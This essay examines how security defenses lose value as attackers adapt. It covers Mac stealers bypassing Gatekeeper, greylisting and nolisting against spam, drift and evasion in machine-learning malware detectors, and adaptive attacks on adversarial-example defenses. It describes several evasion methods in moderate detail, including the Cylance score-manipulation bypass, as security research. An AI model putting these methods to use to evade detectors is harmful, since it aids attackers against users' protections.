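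O'Donnell's model also assumes that a criminal must pick one platform. Suppose a gang can attack both, and can infect one in every 1,000 Macs and earn $5 from each. It would make $25,000 if there were 5 million Macs and $300,000 if there were 60 million. If the malware costs $50,000 to write, the gang should ignore the Mac in the first case and attack it in the second, however much money there is in Windows. Its decision depends on the number of Macs rather than their market share. A newcomer might even prefer Macs because Windows was crowded with other criminals. The model leaves out this effect, since it treats victims as worth the same no matter how many criminals compete for them.

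Mac victims may also have been worth more to criminals than Windows victims, since ABC News described Mac owners as affluent. If a Mac victim is worth *r* times as much as a Windows victim, the threshold becomes (1 − *d*)/(1 − *d* + *r*). With O'Donnell's original 80% detection rate and an *r* of 1.6, the threshold is 11%. Richer victims would therefore explain the timing of Flashback as well as better antivirus software does, and we can't tell from the record which explanation is right.

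How easily criminals can reach victims also matters. When Mac malware was spreading through rigged Google image search results, F-Secure argued that the boom was due as much to Google's search problem as to Apple's market share, and that it would end when Google fixed the problem.

Arce's own model lets users choose their platform and criminals divide themselves between the two. In equilibrium, the ratio of the platforms' market shares equals the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities. This implies an implausibly large difference in vulnerability, although the model's assumptions sound more realistic. Arce gives Windows 91% of the PC market and the Mac 7.5%, a ratio of about 12, so an attack on a Mac would have to be nearly 150 times as likely to succeed as one on Windows. People obviously choose computers for reasons besides security.

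Only the direction of the effects in O'Donnell's argument still holds. Macs should become more attractive to criminals as they become more common, PCs become better defended and tools become cheaper, and all three changes have happened since 2008.

### Password stealers for rent

The volume of Mac attacks grew gradually, and Flashback did not bring it up to Windows levels. In 2021 Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said in court that the Mac had a level of malware Apple found unacceptable. According to Slashdot's *Craig Federighi Says the Mac Has An 'Unacceptable' Malware Problem*, he described infections that could affect hundreds of thousands of people a week. He had a motive to say this, because he was defending Apple's tighter control of the iPhone.

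The main threat now is the stealer, a program that copies saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to a criminal. *The Mac Malware of 2025* (Wardle, 2026) found that stealers were the most common type of new Mac malware for the second year running. Most are sold as a service to separate teams, who spread them through malicious advertisements, fake updates and web pages that trick people into installing them. Many stealers are clones of older ones, so even their developers often have little to invent.

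The best-known, Atomic, has appeared in public reports since at least April 2023, according to Sophos' *Why AMOS matters*. A criminal who buys a product like this no longer has to learn how a Mac works, so the switching cost that Savage described is now just the seller's fee. Moonlock's *2025 macOS threat report* (2025) describes rival sellers competing by adding features and cutting prices.

The way criminals make money has changed too. They used to need large numbers of infected PCs, for instance to send spam, but a stealer can make a good profit from a few people. Microsoft, which has been tracking three Mac stealer campaigns since late 2025, warns that a software developer's stolen credentials can give attackers access to a company's source code and cloud systems. Criminals now target Mac users specifically. In *Macfinger ClickFix campaign*, Duncan (2026) reports finding legitimate websites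 in September 2026 that had been hacked to add code that singled out visitors on Macs.

It is much harder to say how many Macs criminals infect. Security companies like to count variants, but a criminal can repackage one program as thousands of variants, and one program, Flashback, infected 700,000 machines. Variant counts measure how active malware authors and analysts are, not how many people lost anything. David Perry of the antivirus company Trend Micro admitted in *The unexamined life* that his industry produces almost all its statistics for its own purposes.

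Counts of infected machines can also mislead. In April 2012 Sophos announced that one Mac in five carried malware, but the total included Windows malware, and the sample was 100,000 Macs whose owners had recently downloaded Sophos's free antivirus program (Burt, 2012, *One in Five Macs Infected With Malware*). Sources conflict even about a single stealer, Atomic. Moonlock says it "mysteriously disappeared" in 2025, yet it accounted for almost 40% of Sophos's Mac protection updates that year.

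Incident records are better because someone has investigated each incident. The security company Red Canary counts threats that got past its customers' other defenses. Its *2025 Threat Detection Report* (2025) found five times as many on Macs in 2024 as in 2023. But the count covers only one company's customers, mostly organizations, and would rise if they bought more Macs. None of these sources gives the yearly chance of infection for a Mac and for a comparable PC, which would settle the matter.

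### Apple closes a Gatekeeper workaround

Red Canary's records show one Apple defense working and attackers getting around it. Gatekeeper, part of the Mac's operating system, blocks applications unless their developers have submitted them to Apple for scanning. For years users could override it by holding down the Control key while clicking on an application, and stealers came with instructions to do so.

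In August 2024, Apple announced that this shortcut would stop working in Sequoia, the next version of the system (Michael Tsai's blog, 2024). Users would instead have to approve the application in the system settings. The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS Sequoia ships next week; here’s a SilentKnight update for it* (2024) gave the release date as September 16.

Red Canary's stealer detections dropped sharply that month. Of the stealer infections it recorded in 2024, 95% came before September and 5% after, so the monthly average fell by 85% to 90%.

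Red Canary credits Apple's change, and the timing fits, but the drop may be too fast for the change alone to explain. Sequoia was an optional upgrade, so many Macs would have kept the old system and its shortcut for months. Perhaps the criminals stopped spreading stealers that would soon be obsolete, or perhaps one large distribution team happened to quit, which one company's data can't rule out.

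Attackers responded by no longer using applications, though the part of the program that did the stealing hardly changed. Gatekeeper checks applications, but it does not stop a user from typing commands into Terminal, the Mac's program for controlling the system by text. Criminals had already been tricking Windows users into pasting in commands, supposedly to fix a fault or prove they were human, and in 2025 they began doing the same to Mac users. Red Canary's *Mac malware* reports that the trick worked rather well, partly because many Mac users were used to installing legitimate software this way.

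The fall in infections lasted at least three and a half months, through the end of 2024, and faded at some point in 2025. Red Canary gives no monthly figures for that year, so a decay half-life cannot be calculated. Some of the gain may be permanent, since Gatekeeper still stops the old kind of attack and some people who would have Control-clicked will balk at pasting in a command. The attackers needed no new flaw to get around Gatekeeper, and Apple's memory tagging does not help when a user willingly runs the malware.

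Apple's next defense, released in late March 2026 with macOS 26.4, warns users when they paste certain commands into Terminal but lets them go ahead, according to MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* (2026). About two weeks later, on April 8, *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026) described a campaign that delivered Atomic through Script Editor, another built-in program, without any pasting.

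Two weeks is a short time for a defense to last, though the figure may overstate how fast the criminals reacted. Malware authors had used Script Editor before, so they had an alternative ready, and this campaign may have started before Apple's release. Criminals also kept using the old method after the warning was introduced. SC Media's *New macOS stealer uses social engineering and coercion* (2026) described a new stealer in July that still began with a command pasted into Terminal and had reached at least 100 victims in 33 countries in about two months. Nobody has published how many people saw Apple's warning and stopped.

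Defenders can also watch for things that are harder for criminals to change. The operators of MacSync, another stealer, switch web addresses so often that blocklists quickly go out of date. But the program behaves much the same across addresses, and Microsoft's analysts found more than 30 related addresses by searching for that behavior, according to the company's *Hunting MacSync Stealer infrastructure through behavioral pivots* (2026).

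## Greylisting, a spam defense that kept working for years

Greylisting, a spam defense from 2003, works because many spam programs try to deliver each message only once. Attackers could easily change this behavior, unlike the behavior Microsoft relies on to track MacSync. Critics expected spammers to adapt quickly, but greylisting still cut spam by more than a third in a 2021 test.

### How greylisting and nolisting work

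When a mail server can't accept a message right away, perhaps because it is overloaded, it replies with a temporary error. The public standard for transferring email requires the sending software to keep the message and try again later.

A greylisting server deliberately gives this temporary error to unfamiliar senders. It checks the network address of the sending computer and the email addresses of the sender and recipient. If that combination is new, the server refuses the message and records the time. Ordinary mail software queues the message and retries some minutes later. The server accepts the retry after a minimum wait, often five minutes, and stops delaying mail from that sender. Many spam programs have moved on to other addresses by then. The internet standard *Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012) explains that volume matters far more to spammers than reliability.

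Nolisting uses a different rule, which requires a sender to try a domain's mail servers in order of priority until one answers. The domain's owner lists a first server that never answers and a second that works. Ordinary mail software goes on to the second, but a spam program that tries only the first delivers nothing.

A spammer can beat both defenses by following the mail standard, as ordinary mail software does. Both designs are public, and anyone can test them by sending a message. If easily beaten defenses always stopped working quickly, these two should have been among the first to fail.

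### Two forecasts from 2003

Harris (2003) proposed greylisting in *The Next Step in the Spam Control War* after trying it on a few mail servers with fewer than 100 users. Harris announced that it was over 97% effective and "resistant to spammer adaptation". Nelson (2003), replying on an anti-spam mailing list, liked the idea but felt 97% was high.

Harris expected spammers to adapt eventually, but he argued that any way around greylisting would make other defenses work better, especially blacklists of the network addresses that spammers use. A spammer who has to try again later from the same address gives blacklist operators time to add that address.

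In jmason.ie's *For Reference* (2003), the blogger Justin Mason predicted that greylisting would work only until it became reasonably common, when the developers of spam programs would add retries. He estimated that a program would have to store about 64 bytes for each address it needed to retry. A million delayed messages would therefore take up 64 megabytes. Everyone would then be back where they started, except that legitimate mail would be slower and spam would waste twice the bandwidth. (The last point is too pessimistic for the usual kind of greylisting, which refuses a message before the sender transmits its contents.)

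Greylisting spread quickly. According to NUUG's *List of black and grey, and the sticky tarpit*, the operating system OpenBSD added it in May 2004 and later turned it on by default in its spam-blocking program. OpenBSD's *Greylisting Implementations*, part of a 2005 talk, noted that versions existed for most major mail servers. Another part, *Effectiveness of Greylisting*, reported that it generally cut mail connections by 50 to 65% at sites including the University of Alberta.

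The first signs of adaptation came a few years later. On a Red Hat mailing list in May 2007, an administrator reported that a few spammers had started resending rejected messages. Woods (2024), who had helped run mail servers for several small internet providers, recalls turning greylisting off on all his servers around the same time. But a study that followed a few servers through 2007 and 2008 found no decline in greylisting's effectiveness.

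### What the server logs showed

In *Greylisting still works*, Levine (2011) examined his own server's logs in November 2011. Over the previous year, the server had greylisted 431,804 sending computers, and 68% of them never tried again. In one recent week, the figure was only 49%. Levine attributed the difference to the shutdown of several botnets (networks of hijacked computers) that evidently did not retry. If he was right, greylisting became less effective because the spammers it stopped had disappeared, which could have happened even if the remaining spammers had not adapted.

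Levine's follow-up post on CircleID a few weeks later, *Greylisting Still Works*, covered 10,616 network addresses over one week. Of these, 36% never retried and another 31% retried only within the first minute, too soon for his server to accept the message. So about two thirds failed to get through, though nearly half of those might have succeeded by waiting a little longer. The figures count addresses rather than messages, and some of the addresses that got through belonged to legitimate senders, so the figures don't show what share of spam greylisting stopped.

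The logs also provide a test of Harris's claim about blacklists. Only 5.3% of the addresses were on a blacklist when they came back, and Levine thought even that figure overstated the benefit of waiting. Addresses blacklisted after that were usually added hours or days later. Pagani, De Astis and colleagues (2016) reported an even weaker effect in conference slides. Their 170-day log had 28,556 cases in which the sender never retried, but only 31 in which a blacklist added the sender during the delay. A longer delay would give blacklists more time, but it would also hold up legitimate mail.

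### Running the spam programs

Server logs can't show which spam programs have adapted, so Pagani and colleagues ran the programs for *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*. They collected 11 samples of the malware that sent 93% of botnet spam in 2014, when botnets sent 76% of all spam. They infected a virtual Windows computer with each sample and redirected its mail to their own server.

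| Spam program | Share of botnet spam | Samples | Did greylisting stop it? | Did nolisting stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutwail | 46.9% | 3 | Yes | No |
| Kelihos | 36.3% | 6 | No | Yes |
| Darkmailer | 7.2% | 1 | Yes | No |
| Darkmailer v3 | 2.6% | 1 | Yes | No |

Kelihos waited at least 300 seconds before retrying, even when the server would have accepted a retry after five seconds. Popular greylisting software uses 300 seconds as its default, so Kelihos's developers probably had greylisting in mind. Cutwail went straight to the last server on the list, as critics of nolisting had said spammers would. Darkmailer tried the servers in the proper order. Each program could get past only one of the two defenses.

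Greylisting therefore stopped about 43% of all spam, nolisting about 27%, and the two together about 70%. But these totals depend on very few programs. A single update adding retries to Cutwail would have reduced greylisting's share to about 7%. The totals also assume that all copies of a program behave alike. The samples of Cutwail and Kelihos did, but Pagani and colleagues had only one sample of each version of Darkmailer.

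Greylisting could noticeably delay legitimate mail or block it. At a University of Milan department with a five-minute minimum wait, only half of the delayed messages arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than 50. Some of those messages were probably spam, so Pagani and colleagues also sent mail from ten large webmail providers to a server with an extreme six-hour wait. Two providers never got their message through, including AOL, which stopped retrying after about half an hour. Five of the ten sent the same message from several network addresses, so a greylisting server could mistake a retry for a new sender. Pagani and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses greylisting has to exempt the webmail providers.

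### Why most spammers did not adapt

Nolisting was rare enough for spammers to ignore. Pagani and colleagues found it on 0.52% of domains, although one of those was among the 15 most popular in the world. Some of these domains may not have been using nolisting but had a first server that was broken. Kelihos could have reached only about half a percent more domains by getting past nolisting.

Low adoption may also explain why greylisting lasted, but this is hard to check. To find out whether a server uses greylisting, a researcher needs a working email address on that server, so nobody can survey the whole internet. Kelihos's developers evidently thought enough servers used greylisting to make retries worthwhile.

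The storage needed to retry messages explains very little of why greylisting kept working, since a million messages took up 64 megabytes, a manageable amount even in 2003. Spammers also have to write and test new code, and their program has to wait and keep its hijacked computer online. But the spammers behind Kelihos did all of this.

Spammers also had plenty of other addresses to try instead of retrying, although this is a weaker reason than it seems. Servers usually reject mail to nonexistent users before they apply greylisting, so a temporary error suggests that the address is real. Suppose servers accept 30% of messages to untested addresses but 80% of retries. A spammer who can make 1,000 connections would then deliver 300 messages by trying new addresses, or 800 by retrying. The advantage of retrying would be smaller if servers with greylisting also had better filters, because more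 of the accepted messages would end up in junk folders.

At least some spammers seem to have measured what they were losing. The operators of the Cutwail botnet tracked the performance of each hijacked computer and reworked messages that failed a test against spam filters, according to Dark Reading's *Inside One Of The World's Biggest Botnets*. The botnet successfully sent 87.7 billion emails in less than a month of 2010. Mail servers accepted only about 30% of what it sent in that period, according to G5 Cybersecurity's *Behind the curtain of a botnet business*, a brief summary of a news story. Its operators could evidently make money even though most of their messages failed.

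The way spammers sold their services may also have mattered. *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues) explains that criminals often rented botnets. The owner of a rented botnet would have had little reason to fix failed deliveries as long as customers kept paying.

Spammers probably knew about greylisting but earned enough without getting past it. As in O'Donnell's model of Mac malware, the defense lasted because of what attackers could earn elsewhere. By 2014 greylisting was eleven years old and familiar, so little of its remaining protection was novelty advantage in the strict sense.

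### Beaten or bypassed

Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues (2022) report the most recent measurement in *Not that Simple*. They registered 50 expired domains, found that 13 still received spam regularly, and switched those 13 between different server settings each week in 2021. Greylisting cut the volume of spam by 36.9%. The figure in the paper's abstract is "roughly half", but the detailed results don't support it. In a separate test with legitimate senders, only 4 of 436 mail providers failed to retry.

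If we compare the 36.9% with Harris's 97% in 2003 and assume exponential decline, greylisting has a decay half-life of about 13 years. If we start from the 43% that Pagani and colleagues estimated for 2014, the half-life is about 31 years. Neither figure is reliable, because the three tests used different kinds of spam and measured it differently, but both suggest that the decline took years rather than weeks.

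Greylisting can lose its value in two ways. Spammers can beat it by adding retries to their programs. They can also bypass it by sending spam through legitimate mail services, whose servers retry automatically. If *s* is the share of spam that comes from spam programs and *b* is the fraction of that spam which greylisting stops, then

share of all spam stopped = *s* × *b*.

For 2014, this was 0.76 × 0.57, or 43%. If the programs that sent half of the spam greylisting used to stop learned to retry, *b* would halve and greylisting would stop only about 22% of spam. If half of the spam from botnets moved to ordinary mail accounts, *s* would halve, with the same result. But in the second case, greylisting would still stop every program it stopped before, so a test on old spam programs would show no decline even though users were getting more spam.

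Exemptions make greylisting easier to bypass. Kucherawy and Crocker recommend exempting well-known mail services because they are certain to retry, but warn that abusers can exploit the exemptions. Spam from a hijacked account at an exempt service arrives without delay.

The 2021 results suggest that spammers had at least partly beaten greylisting, since 63% of the usual spam got past it. Holzbauer and colleagues also tried a server that refused unencrypted connections, and only 34% got through. Unless the mix of spam changed a lot from week to week, at least 29% of it came from senders that got past greylisting but did not use encryption. Every large mail provider they tested could connect to the encrypted-only server, so spam sent through those providers should have been among the 34%. The other 29% therefore probably came mostly from spam programs that retried or happened to send the same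 person a second message.

Abandoned domains probably attract cruder spam than active mailboxes do, so a larger share of the spam people receive may come through legitimate services. The 2021 test can't show whether bypassing has made greylisting irrelevant for active mailboxes.

Mail administrators still disagree about greylisting's value. Woods said in 2024 that spammers had adapted long ago, but others on the NetBSD-Users mailing list (2024) replied that it still blocked a lot of spam on their servers. cPanel, a widely used web-hosting program, still offered greylisting in July 2026, according to its documentation page *Greylisting*.

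The delay has become a bigger problem because many websites now email login codes that expire within minutes. In November 2025, an administrator in the mailop thread *Greylisting effectiveness vs. drawbacks* complained that greylisting often made these codes arrive too late. Vsevolod Stakhov, who develops the spam filter Rspamd, recommended delaying only suspicious messages, to give other filters time to recognize the same links or text elsewhere. The logs from 2011 and 2016 give some reason to doubt that a short delay helps much, but they cover only blacklists of network addresses, and filters that examine a message's contents may recognize new spam sooner.

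## Machine-learning malware detectors and their decay after release

Unlike greylisting, which filters messages by how the sender behaves, antivirus software has to examine the file itself. Traditionally, it keeps a list of signatures, which are distinctive pieces of known malware, and blocks any file that contains one. Malware authors respond by altering or repackaging their programs until nothing on the list matches. This takes little effort because the programs still do the same thing afterwards.

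To build a learned detector, a developer collects large numbers of harmful and harmless files, measures thousands of properties of each, and trains a model to turn those measurements into a single score. The properties might include the file's date stamp, number of sections, and text. Changing a few bytes can defeat a signature but leaves almost all of these properties as they were, so the tricks malware authors had developed against signatures did not at first work on learned detectors. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the security firm Skylight Cyber, describes a test in which the firm's researchers changed one byte of a well-known hacking tool. They said this was enough to get it past many antivirus products, but Cylance's learned detector still rated it as highly malicious.

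### Two years without updates

Cylance claimed that its product, CylancePROTECT, could recognize malware that did not exist yet. SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018) ran a model from May 2015, without updates or internet access, against 45 malicious programs that had appeared since. These were five variants from each of nine well-known families of related malware. The model stopped 43 of the 45, which had appeared an average of 25 months after it was built, and blocked almost nothing legitimate. Cylance (2018) announced that customers could skip updates for over two years and still be protected from every family in the test.

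Cylance sponsored the test and chose the models. The sample is also smaller than it looks, since variants of one family resemble each other, and all five versions of the WannaCry ransomware date from the same month. The main limitation is that SE Labs used malware as it found it, without altering the files to evade Cylance, and doesn't report whether any of the malware's writers had tried to do so. The result shows that the model performed well against two years of existing malware, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

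### The Cylance bypass

Skylight published its study of the product on July 18, 2019. Its researchers, who said they were not AI experts, found a score for each file in the product's logs, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. They then worked out how to run the scoring software themselves, so they could see how any change to a file affected its score.

The model used about 7,000 features, and most looked hard to manipulate. But Cylance had added a separate list of exceptions that could override the model for certain kinds of program, one of them for a popular video game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had also trained the model to accept the game, and that text from the game would therefore make other files look harmless. When they added this text to the hacking tool, its score went from −852 to 999, and the tool still worked.

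The same treatment got all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 past the detector, as well as 88.5% of a collection of 384 malicious files.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the flaw but denied that it was a universal bypass, saying the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center reported in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the company's own tests found a 50% success rate, and added that an attacker would need little effort regardless.

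The dispute over "universal" is partly about what counts as the product. Skylight ran some of its altered files on machines with Cylance installed, and nothing stopped the files. But Cylance's notice to its partners, reproduced in Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, advised them to set two other protections to block, which suggests that some customers ran without those protections.

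The company had a fix for its cloud-based scoring by July 21, three days after Skylight published, and said an update for customers' computers would follow within days. The company added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when a few features counted for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. On September 7, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

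A little over four years passed between the May 2015 model and the public bypass, but as with Apple's memory tagging, the gap mostly reflects when someone decided to look for one. Skylight doesn't say how many hours its work took. In 2018 Cylance had advertised protection without updates, but in a statement that the CERT Coordination Center quoted in 2019, it said that machine-learning models "do require periodic retraining and field servicing when appropriate".

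### Concept drift and the tests that hide it

A learned detector can also get worse when nobody is attacking it, because of concept drift, a change after training in the data it has to judge. Phone makers add new functions to their systems, developers change how they write apps, and criminals launch new families of malware, so apps gradually become less like the 2014 apps a model was trained on.

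Many published tests missed this decay because they mixed files from different dates. A common method, tenfold cross-validation, divides a collection of files at random into ten parts, trains the detector on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this with each part as the test. If the collection covers three years, the detector will often have trained on files newer than the ones in its test. It will also have trained on samples from nearly every malware family in the test, including families that would have been new to it in real use.

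Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The harmful and harmless files in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a model can score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in the world, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

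The third rule matters because researchers usually score detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (*P*), the share of flagged files that are malware, and recall (*R*), the share of malware that the detector flags. The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malware, it flags 80 harmful apps and 45 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 of the 1,000 are malware, the same detector flags 720 harmful apps and only 5 harmless ones, and its F1 rises to 0.89.

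Pendlebury and colleagues applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016 and retested two well-known academic detectors. Drebin uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid uses the way an app's functions call one another. With cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on a collection that was 86% malware.

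### Area under time

A single F1 score for two years hides when the losses happened, so Pendlebury and colleagues also scored each month separately. To compare detectors, they summarized the monthly scores as the area under time (AUT), which is the average height of the line joining them. For *N* periods with scores *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, with *n* = *N*,

AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃)/2 + … + (*f*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ)/2] / (*N* − 1).

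If a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive periods, the averages of neighboring scores are 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55, and the AUT is their mean, 0.67. A detector that stayed at 0.67 would get the same AUT, and so would one with the same four scores in reverse order, improving from 0.5 to 0.9. AUT is good for ranking detectors over a fixed period, but it doesn't measure how fast they decay.

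Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, showed how quickly detectors decay by calculating AUT over shorter windows. They again trained on apps from 2014 but tested on four years of apps, from 2015 to 2018. Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth. Calculated by quarter, it stayed near 0.75 for nine months before falling, and toward the end it dropped from 0.55 to 0.14 in a single quarter. The decline is far from a smooth exponential curve, so a half-life fitted to it would depend heavily on which months were included.

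Deep learning's advantage over Drebin also disappeared in the longer test. Over two years, a deep-learning detector had held up better than Drebin, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58. Over four years, a deep-learning version of Drebin scored 0.49 and the original 0.50.

Windows malware seems to drift more slowly than Android malware. Kan and colleagues found an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months for a Windows detector trained on only three months of data. They suggest that Windows changes less quickly than Android, which may partly explain why Cylance's old model did so well.

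### Decay in newer data

In *LAMDA* (2025), Haque, Hossain and colleagues assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later years. The detector that performed best at the start used LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees.

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
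|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 and December 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Almost all of the decline in performance came from missed malware. False alarms became rarer, so a company that judged its detector by users' complaints would have seen nothing wrong while the detector missed more than half of the malware.

The starting score is slightly inflated because the model was tested on apps from December 2013 after training on most of 2014. The later F1 scores also vary widely from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 28 points. They dropped sharply in 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again in 2024. Malware was scarce in the collection in 2017 and from 2023 onward, which lowers F1 even if the detector is no worse. The share of malware missed is better evidence of decay because it doesn't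 depend on how common malware is in the collection.

How fast an Android malware detector decays also depends on the collection of apps. On an older collection, the same method fell from 86% to 67% in the first later year tested, then stayed at about 68% for the next four.

Decay can be too small to notice over a few months. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, trained a detector on a year of Windows, Android, Linux and PDF files and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. It caught 94.5% of the malware while flagging 1% of harmless files. The test was too short to show any drift over a longer period.

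### Telling drift from evasion

Pendlebury and colleagues describe a deliberate attack on a detector as a worst case of concept drift. Attacks and ordinary drift look alike in a chart of monthly scores, but the difference matters here because a defense loses the advantage of being new when attackers work on defeating it, while ordinary drift would happen anyway.

Neither *TESSERACT* nor *LAMDA* can separate decay caused by evasion from decay with other causes. Malware authors probably had little reason to target Drebin, an academic detector, but they worked to evade commercial antivirus programs, and some of those changes may have fooled Drebin by accident. Both studies also count an app as malware only if at least four antivirus programs flag it, and as harmless if none do. An app that evaded every antivirus program would therefore count as harmless, so the measured decay leaves out the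 most successful evasion.

Skylight's experiment separates the effect of disguise from the effect of newer malware, because the researchers tested existing malware with only its disguise changed. The experiment shows what a deliberate attacker could do, but not that any criminal did it.

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce and colleagues tested a detector on two groups of malicious files. The first was 6,315 files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first, but that at least five flagged when the files were scanned again a month or more later. The second was 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from the training data. They mixed each group with the same 303,000 harmless files and measured how well the detector ranked the malware above the harmless files, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.57 on the files that antivirus products had missed and 0.90 on the new families.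 *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes the 0.57 score as a substantial drop.

Age can't easily explain the 0.57, because Joyce and colleagues drew those files from the whole collection period, including the year that supplied the training data. The proportions of malware don't explain it either. The group of missed files was larger, which should have made a high score easier to get. So files that evade other detectors are much harder to catch than files that are merely new. But nobody knows whether their authors disguised them on purpose, and they can't have been aiming at this detector, which did not exist yet. (The detector's score on its ordinary test, 0.997, comes from a set that was half malware, so it isn't comparable with the other two.)

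### What retraining restores

The usual response to drift is to retrain the detector on recent files, but identifying which of those files are malware is expensive. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore tested active learning, in which analysts label only the files that the detector classifies with the least confidence. The researchers retrained both academic detectors every month for two years.

| Share of new apps labeled | Labels over two years | Drebin's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
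|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For Drebin, labeling 709 apps, about 1% of the total, produced more than half of the improvement that labeling all 71,988 did. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, the smaller set would take about nine days to label and the full set about 900, longer than the two-year test.

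Kan and colleagues report that, over a four-year test period, full monthly retraining raised the AUT (a measure of performance over time) of Drebin, an Android malware detector, from 0.50 to 0.79. Labeling 1% of apps raised it to 0.63. Even full retraining didn't reach the 0.85 that Drebin got in cross-validation, where it could train on apps newer than the ones it was tested on.

These results are probably optimistic. The researchers gave the detectors correct labels every month, but earlier work cited by Pendlebury and colleagues found that antivirus programs take about a year to settle on whether a file is malicious. A company retraining in real time would have to use early, less reliable verdicts, which are most likely to be wrong about the malware that is best at hiding. The apps are also from 2018 or earlier, and the drift in *LAMDA* suggests that later years may be harder.

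Retraining can help a detector recognize new malware, but it is less certain to stop deliberate evasion, because an attacker can study the new model just as Skylight studied the old one. Cylance went further than retraining by removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center thought the patch would stop the published trick and make similar ones harder to find, but that attackers could almost certainly still evade the detector by manipulating the remaining features. It based this on successful attacks against similar models that recognize faces and road scenes, and it knew of no public evidence on whether program files are harder to manipulate than pictures.

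## Published machine-learning defenses retested by adaptive attackers

Researchers have studied evasion much more closely with pictures than with program files. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have published hundreds of defenses against adversarial examples, and others have retested dozens of them with attacks designed to defeat them. Both groups publish their methods, so we can see why a defense failed.

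### Defensive distillation and the ten detectors

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They trained one network to recognize images, then trained another on the first network's probabilities (say, an 80% chance that an image shows a 7 and a 20% chance that it shows a 1) instead of plain labels. On one of their test networks, attack success fell from 95% to less than 0.5%.

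Eight months later, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained why the attack had failed. A classifier gives each possible label a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Distillation made the raw scores about 80 times larger. The old attack used those scores to choose which pixels to change, but it weighted every change in a score equally, even for labels that had no chance of being chosen, and the larger scores made this mistake much worse.

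Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down, made the attack follow the probabilities, and simplified how it picked pixels. Its success rate on handwritten digits rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and it changed fewer than 5% of the pixels on average. The same attack fooled an ordinary network on 86% of images, so distillation had not made the network any harder to fool. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.)

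In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped another existing attack. This was weak evidence, because nobody had designed that attack for distilled networks either. By August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) had introduced three attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

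Other researchers built detectors meant to identify and reject altered pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten of these detectors. Some attackers did not know there was a detector, others knew its type and training method, and the best-informed had a complete copy.

One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits from attackers who did not know about it, but attackers with a copy got past it every time. Its one lasting benefit was that these attackers had to alter digits about 10% more and small color photographs less than 5% more.

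Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about them, because the developers had tested them with weak attacks. A retest can therefore lower a defense's score because the new attack is stronger, even if it exploits nothing specific to that defense.

### How obfuscated gradients hide a weakness

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defenses that claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model, except those with mathematical proofs, so the sample wasn't limited to weak defenses. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design hides from an attacker how to alter a picture to fool the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven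 completely and the other partly.

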